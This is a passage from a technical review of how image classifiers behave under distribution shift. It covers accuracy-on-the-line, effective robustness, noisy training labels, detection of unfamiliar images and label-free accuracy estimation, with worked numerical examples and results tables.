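In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so w · u and the last term are both close to zero. Every classifier then lies near a line with slope a/c, whichever w its training produced. If a new instrument reduces the distance between the centres by 30% without changing the spread, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy gets about 87.5% on the new data.

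The argument requires w to be unrelated to u. Pretraining on other data can break this condition if those data contain information about the shift, and a pretrained model may then lie above the line. The argument also requires the clouds to keep their shape. If they are longer in some directions than in others, adding equal noise in every direction changes their shape, and the line can disappear.

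Miller and colleagues tested the second prediction on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with equal Gaussian noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. The theory is still far from describing real datasets, since it covers only two classes and always puts the intercept near zero, while many of the fitted lines need a different intercept.

### Effective robustness

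Given a line, target accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness, because a model can raise it simply by being better on all images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured how far a model lies above the line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy

In one comparison, the first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the second's from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the target data, but the example line with β = 1 and α = −0.5 predicts 63.4% for the first model and 78.3% for the second. The first therefore has an effective robustness of +11.6 points and the second −2.3 points.

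High effective robustness can also be worthless. Miller and colleagues note that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can lift it above the line. If a ten-class model with 90% ID and 78.3% OOD accuracy guesses half the time, its accuracies fall to 50% and 44.1%. The line predicts 30.9% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is now +13 points, although it has lost 34 points of OOD accuracy. For this reason Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique brings to the model it modifies, and a useful technique must raise both effective and relative robustness.

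*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It used 78 models, trained only on ImageNet's usual training set and without any special robustness technique, to fit lines that predict accuracy on new data from accuracy on ImageNet's usual test set. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the new data exceeds that prediction. On ImageNetV2, among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, those with the clearest positive effective robustness had trained on much more data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 percentage points, and networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. But more data did not always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

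Techniques that protect against synthetic changes mostly did not protect against natural ones. Among models with special training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to digital image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks (tiny pixel changes computed to cause errors). Similarly, in later camera experiments by Baek and colleagues, training on digital distortions slightly lowered accuracy on re-photographed images.

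There were exceptions on ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings and other renditions, where a combination of two augmentation methods raised effective robustness by 11.2 points and some models trained on extra data reached 29.1 points. Adversarially trained models also averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness on two datasets of nearly identical video frames, but their relative robustness was negative on both, so ordinary training still gave higher accuracy.

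The way a test set is made can also bend the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on it. Above that level, each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The bend comes from this selection of images, so it would appear even if every label were correct.

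### Why CLIP departed from the line

CLIP classifies images by comparing them with short texts, so it can work without training on the source dataset, which is called zero-shot classification. Miller and colleagues found that two public CLIP models were slightly above the line for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. Ordinary ImageNet networks that classified the small CIFAR pictures without any training on CIFAR-10 were even further above it. They followed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both sets.

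Part of the departure from the usual line may have little to do with learning from text. A model that has never trained on CIFAR-10 can't have adapted to the peculiarities of its images, so its accuracy should drop less on CIFAR-10.2. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, the networks returned to the usual line. On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuned networks followed a different line from networks trained without pretraining, perhaps because ImageNet shows objects from more angles than the wildlife cameras do.

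Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's advantage comes from having trained on images like those in the target test set. If CLIP trained on many sketches, a test set of sketches is new to an ImageNet network but not to CLIP, and comparing their positions relative to one line is misleading. The other view is that a varied collection teaches features that also work on unfamiliar images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2022 study by Alex Fang and others, which found that the distribution of CLIP's training data, not its quantity, determines its robustness. That finding fits both views, since a broad distribution is also more likely to include images like the target's. Removing those images and retraining CLIP is a more direct test.

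The architecture may matter too. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced the usual transformer with a Mamba network, another kind of sequence model. On ImageNet-O, one of five shifted test sets, CLIMP trained on the CC12M collection outperformed a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. This compares only raw accuracy on one test set, so it doesn't show that CLIMP exceeds the accuracy predicted from familiar data by more than CLIP does.

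Newer models trained on image-text pairs or very large image collections still have an advantage on ImageNetV2. The 36 that Guo tested score on average about 4.5 points higher than the 2019 fit predicts. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 81.35% on ImageNet and 70.89% on ImageNetV2, less than one point above the 70.1% that the same fit predicts. The two results come from different models and rely on an old fit, but they match earlier findings that models gain accuracy and lose effective robustness as fine-tuning proceeds.

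The advantage also depends on the kind of shift. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP's vision transformers tended to rank below supervised ones on images with Gaussian noise. The main cause was the preprocessing, which subtracts one constant from the pixel values and divides by another. CLIP-type models became more robust with the constants from an older network, Inception. A robustness score can therefore depend on choices other than the pretraining data.

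In *CNS-Bench* (2025), model size by itself explains little of the OOD accuracy. The benchmark applied nuisance changes to images in gradual steps, and larger DeiT3 models lost less accuracy. But when ID accuracy was controlled for, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358. The larger models did better because they were more accurate to begin with, as the line relating ID to OOD accuracy would predict.

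### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

A model can also improve on source data by using something that fails on target data. Suppose that in a two-class problem the scanner's colour matches the class for 90% of source images but only 50% of target images, while the tissue itself lets a classifier reach 80% on both. This invented example shows what happens as the classifier relies on colour for more of its decisions:

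| Decisions based on colour | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 65% |
| All | 90% | 50% |

Choosing the classifier with the best source accuracy would select the worst one for the target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training labels combined with many nuisance features can also make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises, but here colour has that effect even when every label is correct.

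Teney and colleagues looked for such inverse relationships in Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained on it from different random starts and retrained only the final layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the ten networks, longer retraining tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy.

Accuracy on familiar data varied little, so they also trained sets of 24 final layers, with a penalty that discouraged the layers in each set from relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracy, which made it clear that in several groups, accuracy on new data rose with accuracy on familiar data, peaked and then fell.

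Researchers can miss an inverse trend between ID and OOD accuracy because of how they sample models. When Teney and colleagues kept only ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes over the data and plotted all ten groups together, the points formed a nearly vertical band, as in an earlier large study. The classifiers had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, with no sign of an inverse trend. Many studies also discard models with lower ID accuracy at the start, so they can't find out whether any of those models have higher OOD accuracy.

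The team found inverse relationships of varying strength in four of five other datasets, one of which contains text. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different stages of training. These experiments show that the trade-off occurs on commonly used datasets, but they don't measure how common it is. On Camelyon17, the clearest evidence for the trade-off comes from retrained final layers. Other methods that use knowledge of the task have achieved higher ID and OOD accuracy on that dataset than the best in these experiments.

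### Do benchmarks on the line test for misleading cues?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that, across seven datasets, careful ordinary training matched the best methods designed to handle new data sources. This was surprising because many of those methods are meant to stop a model from using cues that fail on other sources.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, offer an explanation. If a cue still works in the target data, relying on it does not lower a model's accuracy, so a method that removes it brings no improvement. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on misleading cues and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy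 Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the correlation between the cue and the label must reverse in the target data or become much weaker relative to noise.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gives a medical example in its account of the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A classifier for collapsed lung had learned to look for a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. This cue can also work at another hospital, as can the tubes and ventilators that Rafferty and Rajan warn about. The classifier may therefore lie on the line and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

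In most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues examined, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on new data, so the researchers consider these datasets unsuitable for testing reliance on misleading cues. They recommend looking for real-world events that changed a correlation, such as a pandemic. A laboratory whose target data resemble one of these datasets can still use it to learn which model does best on such data, but it cannot conclude that the model ignores cues that might fail at a third site.

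Averages can also hide failures within one target dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method, OODSelect, to find groups of target images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the target data, even though the two accuracies rose together across the full dataset.

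Because the method searches for such groups, finding a few images that fit is unsurprising. Large groups of images with similar content are stronger evidence. Wrong target labels could produce some of the same pattern, since a better model may contradict a wrong label more often. It is therefore important to check the labels of the selected images before attributing the pattern to a misleading cue.

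Such cues also mislead large vision-language models. On the benchmark from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which is built around misleading correlations, the best model tested in mid-2025 reached only 37.9% accuracy. That figure covers images where the cues mislead, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary images or to the performance of late-2026 models.

### Choosing a model with the line

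If earlier models' accuracies on the source and target data fall close to a line for a particular shift, a new model trained in a similar way on the same source data will probably follow that line. Among such models, the one with the higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy is usually the better choice for the target data. Miller and colleagues also found that several shifts from the same source often show lines together, so a line for one shift makes a line for a similar shift more likely.

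A small lead in ID accuracy is weaker evidence that a model will do better on new data. For some shifts, Miller and colleagues conjecture that ordinary models stay within one point of the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. On the example line, ID accuracies of 94.5% and 95% predict OOD accuracies about one point apart. If each prediction may be off by a point, either model could be better on the target data. Even a very high R² doesn't show which of the two is better, because it mostly reflects the large differences between weak and strong models.

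The line also gives no accuracy in advance, because β and α must come from target data with labels, although some methods estimate them from how often networks agree on unlabelled images. Suppose a laboratory labels some target images and finds that two models with ID accuracies of 80% and 95% reach 60% and 85% there. The slope and intercept are

β = (1.04 − 0.25) / (1.64 − 0.84) ≈ 0.97

α ≈ 1.04 − 0.97 × 1.64 ≈ −0.57

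The line predicts that a third model with 90% ID accuracy will score about 75% on the new data. But a straight line passes through any two points, so two models cannot show whether the relationship is linear. If the third model scores 60%, either the laboratory's estimate is poor or the shift is like Camelyon17, where ID accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model.

Even a well-measured line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data describes only one shift and one group of models. In the plankton experiments, AlexNet did better than ResNet-18 on images from other instruments, but without their accuracies on the training instrument, we can't tell whether either network departed from such a line, or whether there was a line for those instruments at all.

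## Do wrong training labels do more harm when the data change?

Some of the damage that wrong training labels do to a classifier may appear only when the images change. Sanyal and colleagues found conditions under which wrong labels even reverse the usual relation between accuracy on source data and accuracy on target data, so that the networks with the highest source accuracy have the lowest target accuracy.

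### How a network fits a wrong label

Large networks can usually fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. Suppose a training set contains 100 images of the Golgi apparatus, one of them mislabelled "peroxisome". The features that identify a Golgi apparatus look much the same in all 100 images, so the network can't use them to fit the wrong label. It has to rely on something peculiar to that image, such as a bright speck or an unusual background. Each wrong label memorised this way makes the network give more weight to nuisance features.

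These extra weights may do little harm on new images from the same source. In an invented example, a classifier scores each image by adding 1.0 from the cell itself to small contributions from 100 nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. The classification is correct if the score is above zero. If the nuisance features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, their contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.3 × √100 = 0.3. The score then falls below zero for fewer than one image in 2,000.

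A new microscope now changes each nuisance feature by 0.15. If every change goes against the sign of the feature's weight, the score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5, to an average of −0.5, and the classifier gets about 95% of these images wrong. If the changes go in random directions, they also mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.15. The harm therefore depends both on how many nuisance features the classifier uses and on whether the changes go against the signs of their weights.

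### When better source accuracy goes with worse target accuracy

Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, which was whether the digit was below five. They corrupted a share of the training labels and trained small networks of different widths until each fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set had clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. With more noise, the relation turned negative.

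The larger experiment used satellite images, on which Miller and colleagues had found one of their tightest lines. The images showed five kinds of site, such as military facilities, in five regions of the world. Sanyal and colleagues made region a misleading cue by selecting training images so that 90% of them followed a fixed pairing of region and label. They also corrupted each training label with a probability of 0.5. They fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The target images came from later years and did not follow the pairing.

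| Wrong training labels | Planted region–label pairing | Network fits every training label | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| Yes | No | Not stated | Almost none |

ID and OOD accuracy were negatively related only when the labels were noisy, the model fit the training data completely, and the planted pairing was present. With noise but no planted pairing, ID accuracy did not predict OOD accuracy, as on the tissue tiles of Camelyon17.

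The networks that did not fit every label were narrower, more strongly regularised or stopped earlier, so complete fitting is not the only difference between the second and third rows. Sanyal and colleagues suspect that training on wrong labels does some of this harm from the start and that the harm is greatest when the network has fitted them all. The experiment also compares networks trained on the same labels, so it shows which of them to choose but not how many points are lost to wrong labels on source and target images.

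### A lower limit on the error after a shift

To explain the reversal, Sanyal and colleagues proved a theorem about linear classifiers. The classifier multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i, adds the results, and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Some features carry the signal, which separates the two classes perfectly, and the rest are nuisance features. A shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature and leaves the signal unchanged. The theorem uses these quantities:

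- m is the number of nuisance features with a weight other than zero.
- τ and M are the smallest and largest absolute values of those m weights.
- γ measures how strongly the shift works against the classifier. If ν_i is the average change in feature i, then γ can be any positive number up to −Σ w_i ν_i / Σ |w_i|, with both sums over the m features.
- σ limits how much the change in one feature varies around its average. For a normal distribution, it is the standard deviation.
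- C is the highest score that any image has before the shift.

The changes in different features must be independent of each other, γ must be positive, and C must be no larger than τγm. For any image that the classifier correctly calls positive, the probability that the shift pushes its score to zero or below is then at least

1 − e^(−Γ), with Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

The formula follows from comparing two effects of adding nuisance features. On average, the shift lowers the score by at least τγm, which grows in proportion to m. The random variation around that average has a spread of at most σM√m, which grows more slowly. An image keeps its correct class only if the random variation offsets the average drop. The probability of this is at most e^(−Γ) by a Chernoff bound, which limits how often a sum of independent random amounts lands far from its mean.

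With τ = 0.1, γ = 0.5, C = 1, σ = 1 and M = 0.2, the limit rises quickly:

| Nuisance features used (m) | Average fall in score, at least | Spread, at most | Probability of an error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.41 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 2.83 | 0.99 |

The theorem does not involve label noise. A separate result shows that, for a linear model that fits every training label with the smallest possible weights, fitting noisy labels makes at least one nuisance weight large. But the theorem requires every nuisance weight in use to be at least τ, so the two results together do not prove that wrong labels cause errors after a shift.

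In simulations with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, classifiers trained on more data used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. Their accuracy rose on in-distribution data but fell on out-of-distribution data. Without wrong labels, both accuracies rose. When the share of wrong labels is fixed, a larger dataset contains more of them for the classifier to memorise.

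The weak point of the argument is γ. In the simulations, Sanyal and colleagues used the weights of each trained classifier to move each nuisance feature against its weight, which no microscope does. If the 200 features in the last row of the table had equal weights and moved by 0.5 in random directions, γ would typically be about 0.04 in size and could have either sign. The condition on C would then usually fail, and the theorem would not apply. As the team made the shift less directly opposed to the weights, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy gradually became positive again.

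The theorem is compatible with the simple model that Miller and colleagues used to explain accuracy on the line, because their model assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier, while the theorem covers shifts that oppose it. A misleading cue can produce such a shift in real data. If region predicts the label in the training images, the network puts weight on region, which then counts against the correct class in target images where the pairing no longer holds. This may be why the satellite networks showed a negative relation only with the planted pairing.

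### How far random errors resemble human ones

Sanyal and colleagues used only artificial label errors, and a rate of 0.5 is far above the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set, which Northcutt and colleagues put at 5.8% or more and Volkov and colleagues at about 12%. Even at a rate of 0.5, a network could learn the right rule before it started to memorise exceptions if the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other four classes, because the correct label would still be four times as common as any wrong one.

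Human errors, by contrast, cluster on faint images and classes that look alike. A network may be able to fit them with a simple rule, such as one based on brightness, without memorising each one.

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared random errors with more lifelike ones. To make the lifelike errors, they trained a network on clean images and recorded which wrong classes it found most probable for each training image. They then drew the wrong labels from those classes. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on PathMNIST, a set of image tiles showing nine types of tissue from bowel cancer slides:

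| Wrong training labels | Best epoch | Average of the last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| 20%, lifelike | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 50%, random | 93.8% | 52.3% |
| 50%, lifelike | 76.6% | 56.5% |

With random errors, the network did almost as well at its best epoch (pass through the training data) with 50% wrong labels as with 20%, and it lost accuracy only when training continued. With 50% lifelike errors, its best epoch was already 17 points worse, so stopping early can't prevent the loss. Presumably, the wrong label had become the most common one for some kinds of image.

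With 20% of labels wrong, which is closer to the rates in real datasets, the two kinds of error had similar effects. The satellite result is therefore most relevant to scattered mistakes, such as data-entry slips, that a network has to memorise one by one. Errors that depend on how an image looks are more likely to teach the network a wrong rule, which also lowers accuracy on correctly labelled source images. The lifelike errors are a network's confusions rather than doctors', so they answer only part of the question.

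### Using disagreement instead of removing it

When annotators disagree because an image is ambiguous, choosing the majority label discards information. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, kept all the votes. They asked 2,571 crowd workers to classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, many of which are hard to recognise because they are small, and collected about 51 judgements per image. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, each image's soft label is the share of workers who chose each class.

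Training on soft labels uses the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ_c p_people(c) · ln p_network(c)

where the sum covers all classes c. Suppose 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% a dog. A network that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.61, and one that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.39. With the single label "cat", the losses are 0.36 and 0.01, so training pushes the network towards near-certainty. To become so certain about an ambiguous picture, it may have to use nuisance features, much as it does to fit a wrong label.

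Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs with soft labels and again with the usual single labels, using 9,000 of the images each time. They tested them on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's normal training set and on several collections increasingly unlike CIFAR-10. The least similar, ImageNet-Far, includes animals that only loosely fit their class names, such as zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer".

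| Test set | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, single labels | Loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels improved accuracy for every network design on every test set. Peterson and colleagues conclude that soft labels help more as the test data move away from the training data. The gain in percentage points did double, but the share of errors that soft labels removed fell from about 6% to 4%. Soft labels also reduced the loss by 29% on CIFAR-10 and by 38% on ImageNet-Far, which is stronger evidence for the conclusion. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

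The training sets were small and the networks dated from 2019, and ImageNet-Far differs from CIFAR-10 more in what the images show than in the cameras used. Most laboratories cannot afford fifty votes per image, but many medical datasets already have several readings per image, and keeping them separate adds no cost. Soft labels do not help with annotation shift, because they reproduce the voters' habits.

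### Methods that try to ignore wrong labels

Most remedies start from the single recorded labels and try to limit the effect of the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues tested ten of them on seven medical datasets. They fall into four groups:

- Some methods estimate how often annotators confuse each pair of classes and correct the loss accordingly.
- Others change the loss or the parameter updates to make memorising harder. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), for example, penalises a network less for contradicting a label.
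- Sample selection trains only on images whose labels look correct. In Co-teaching, two networks each pick the images on which they have the smallest loss and pass them to the other network for training.
- Semi-supervised methods such as DivideMix and DISC go on using the suspect images but replace or ignore their labels.

The next table gives results on PathMNIST with lifelike errors in half of the training labels. The second column of figures shows what a laboratory could achieve in practice, using the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out validation images, whose labels were also noisy.

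| Method | Best epoch | Epoch chosen by noisy validation | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| SCE | 90.4% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
| DISC | 86.8% | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| DivideMix | 92.3% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Co-teaching | 91.9% | 89.6% | 86.5% |

SCE delayed memorisation but did not prevent it, so it worked only if training stopped in time. In this case, noisy validation labels were good enough for choosing when to stop. Co-teaching was less sensitive to the stopping point, but it used the known noise rate to decide how many images to keep, and a hospital would not know that rate.

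Sample selection can also fail when some classes are rare. On skin images with 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching reached 74.4% at its best epoch, compared with 80.6% for ordinary training. The network learned the rare classes slowly, and many correctly labelled images of them had a higher loss than wrongly labelled images of the common class. Co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled images of two classes early in training and never recognised either class.

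The same could happen to images from a rare instrument. If only a few training images come from a second microscope, the network will probably have a higher loss on them. A program that discards images with high loss would then remove the variety that helps when the data change. The benchmark did not test this, but a laboratory can easily check how many images from each instrument remain after the selection.

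The best method also depended on the kind of error. Co-teaching and CoDis, a related selection method, did best with realistic artificial errors, while SCE and CDR had the highest average accuracy on three datasets with real errors. CDR limits updates to parameters that mainly fit noise. In one of the three datasets, community health workers had graded eye photographs for diabetic damage, and experts set the test labels by consensus. Ma and colleagues improved the semi-supervised methods on the data with real errors by choosing a separate selection threshold for each class and adding regularisation.

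### Noisy labels and several sources at once

Testing whether label noise does more harm after a shift requires source and target accuracies for a model trained on clean labels and one trained on noisy labels. Suppose that noise lowers source accuracy from 95% to 93% and target accuracy from 80% to 70%. Target accuracy falls by eight points more than source accuracy, but accuracy on the line would predict part of this difference for any slightly weaker model. On probit axes, a line with slope 1 through the clean result predicts a target accuracy of about 75% when source accuracy is 93%. Only the remaining five-point drop suggests that noise does special harm under the shift.

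Research on label noise combined with changes in the data is recent. Wiles and colleagues included label noise in their 2021 framework for distribution shift. In 2024, Qiao and Low asked whether domain generalisation methods, which train on several sources to prepare for an unseen one, outperform ordinary training when labels are noisy. Lu and Wang (2025) report in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* that Qiao and Low found noise weakens those methods too.

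Lu and Wang adopted the test from that work, with 25% of training labels flipped at random. Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each network is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. As a ResNet-50 trained on the noisy labels, it fitted more and more of the wrong ones. Its accuracy within the training styles stayed level, but its accuracy on the unseen style gradually fell. This is the clearest sign in ordinary image data of the hidden damage that Sanyal and colleagues describe. Validation on images in the training styles may therefore not reveal when to stop training.

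The next table gives the average accuracy on the unseen source. The sources are four collections of photographs in VLCS, four styles of picture in OfficeHome, and different patient age groups in the skin images.

| Training method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7% | 77.4% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| CORAL (aligns features across sources) | 77.0% | 76.5% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
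| IRM (seeks features that work equally well in every source) | 77.1% | 76.4% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| ERM++ (improved ordinary training) | 82.4% | 77.6% | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| SEPL | 83.7% | 78.7% | 67.5% | 69.5% |

CORAL and IRM were no better than ordinary training on most of the datasets. SEPL, the method that Lu and Wang propose, works on a network that has already finished training:

1. The program freezes the network and trains a small classifier on the output of each of six stages, from early to late layers.
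2. It combines their predictions with the network's own by the Dawid–Skene method, which treats each classifier as an annotator and estimates how often it confuses each pair of classes.
3. It ignores the labels of images on which the combined prediction is uncertain.
4. It retrains the small classifiers on the remaining labels and the unlabelled images, and repeats the process from step 2.

Early layers are less accurate but fit fewer of the wrong labels, so their votes can offset some of the wrong labels that the last layers have memorised. SEPL improved on ERM++ by one to two points. On PACS and OfficeHome, most of the gain over ordinary training came from ERM++, which has no special protection against noise. SEPL also worked best when the share of images whose labels it ignored was close to the true noise rate, which is unknown outside an experiment.

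Label noise did not lower accuracy on every dataset. On VLCS, accuracy with 25% wrong labels was about the same as in published results with clean labels. Lu and Wang's main comparison covers only noisy labels and unseen sources, so it ranks the methods but does not give the four accuracies. Because the labels were flipped at random, it also doesn't show how the methods would perform if each hospital made its own typical mistakes. A network could then learn to recognise the hospital and copy its errors, using a nuisance feature without having to memorise individual images.

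### Noisy labels and images of unknown classes

A new source may also contain things that no training class covers, such as a new species of plankton. Laboratories can add a detector that flags unfamiliar images, usually by computing a score from the trained classifier. A common one is the energy

E = −ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

where z_k is the classifier's output for class k before conversion to a probability. When no class has a high output, the energy is high, and the detector flags the image.

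Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested whether methods for noisy labels preserve this ability. They used seven such methods to train classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with 50% random label noise. They measured detection by AUC, here the probability that an unfamiliar image has a higher energy than a familiar one. The unfamiliar images similar to the training data came from CIFAR-10, and the very different ones showed house numbers, rooms, places, textures and handwritten digits.

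| Method | Accuracy on familiar classes | AUC, similar images | AUC, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3% | 0.761 | 0.639 |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 0.757 | 0.761 |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 0.774 | 0.732 |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 0.768 | 0.604 |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 0.762 | 0.725 |
| RRL | 74.6% | 0.478 | 0.566 |
| L2B | 58.4% | 0.684 | 0.603 |

RRL was only one point less accurate than DivideMix, but it was no better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. ProMix had the highest accuracy but was poor at detecting images very different from the training data, which should be easier. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

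Mao and colleagues trace the problem to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong with low confidence. The energies of these images overlap with those of unfamiliar images. With DivideMix, the AUC for separating misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones was about 0.71 after training on clean labels and about 0.50 after training on noisy ones. This confusion is harmless for some uses, because a person should look at both kinds of image anyway. It matters when the alarm is supposed to indicate something specific, such as the arrival of a new species.

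With real label errors, the most accurate method was not always the best at detecting unfamiliar images. On Food-101N, which contains food photographs with noisy labels, RRL was best at both. On Animal-10N, which has human labelling errors, ProMix was the most accurate at 84.1%. UNICON was only 71.7% accurate but detected unfamiliar images best (0.872 compared with 0.830).

Methods for noisy labels mostly correct a network's predicted probabilities, which may be why good accuracy does not carry over to detection. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, point out that many detectors instead flag an image if its feature vector lies far from those of the training images. After training on correct labels, the vectors of each class form a compact cluster. Wrong labels blur these clusters, and correcting the probabilities does not necessarily restore them. Their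 method, NOODLE, therefore combines a corrected loss with a second training term, which penalises the part of each batch of feature vectors that a few shared directions, roughly one per class, cannot describe. They report better detection than existing methods, particularly with severe noise.

Mao and colleagues tried a different fix. During training, their method creates artificial outliers near the boundaries between classes and pushes the outliers' energy away from that of images with trusted labels. When added to PSSCL on CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise, it raised the AUC for images very different from the training data by 0.024 to 0.062 and slightly improved accuracy. It was less reliable for images similar to the training data, which are the kind a laboratory is more likely to get when it photographs a new species under the same microscope.

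## Can accuracy on new data be estimated without labels?

Label-free accuracy estimation uses a trained classifier's outputs to estimate its accuracy on a whole collection of images, whereas a detector for unfamiliar images uses similar evidence to judge one image at a time. A laboratory needs only the classifier, some labelled source images held out from training, and unlabelled images from the new instrument, which it usually has in large numbers long before anyone labels them.

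### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose two hospitals give a classifier the same 1,000 X-rays but label them by different rules. The classifier's answers match 84% of the first hospital's labels and 72% of the second's. A method that uses only the images and the classifier's outputs gets the same input both times, so it must return the same estimate. Even the best compromise, 78%, is six points off for both hospitals. More unlabelled images would not help, because the two collections would still be identical.

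Assuming covariate shift, meaning that the correct label for any given image stays the same, rules out this case but does not solve the whole problem. When target images resemble source images, we can use the source labels to estimate how often the classifier is right on such images. But if a new microscope produces images unlike any in the source data, the source labels provide no information about them, and the classifier could be right about all of them or none. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind the camera experiments, point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that no method works on every shift without further assumptions.

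### Three estimates from one classifier's confidence

The simplest methods use the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. If its average confidence on the target images is 82%, the average-confidence method predicts an accuracy of 82%. This assumes the classifier is calibrated on the target data, at least on average. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) call the estimate unreliable because neural networks are often miscalibrated.

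They proposed difference of confidences (DoC). In its simplest form, which *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) also uses for comparison, it subtracts the fall in confidence from the source accuracy:

predicted target accuracy = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean target confidence)

If a classifier has 90% accuracy and 94% mean confidence on the source data, and 82% mean confidence on the new data, its predicted accuracy on the new data is 90 − (94 − 82) = 78%. This estimate is correct even if the classifier is overconfident, as long as it is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets (here four points). *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces a version with a separate correction for each predicted class, so that the common classes don't distort the estimate for the rare ones.

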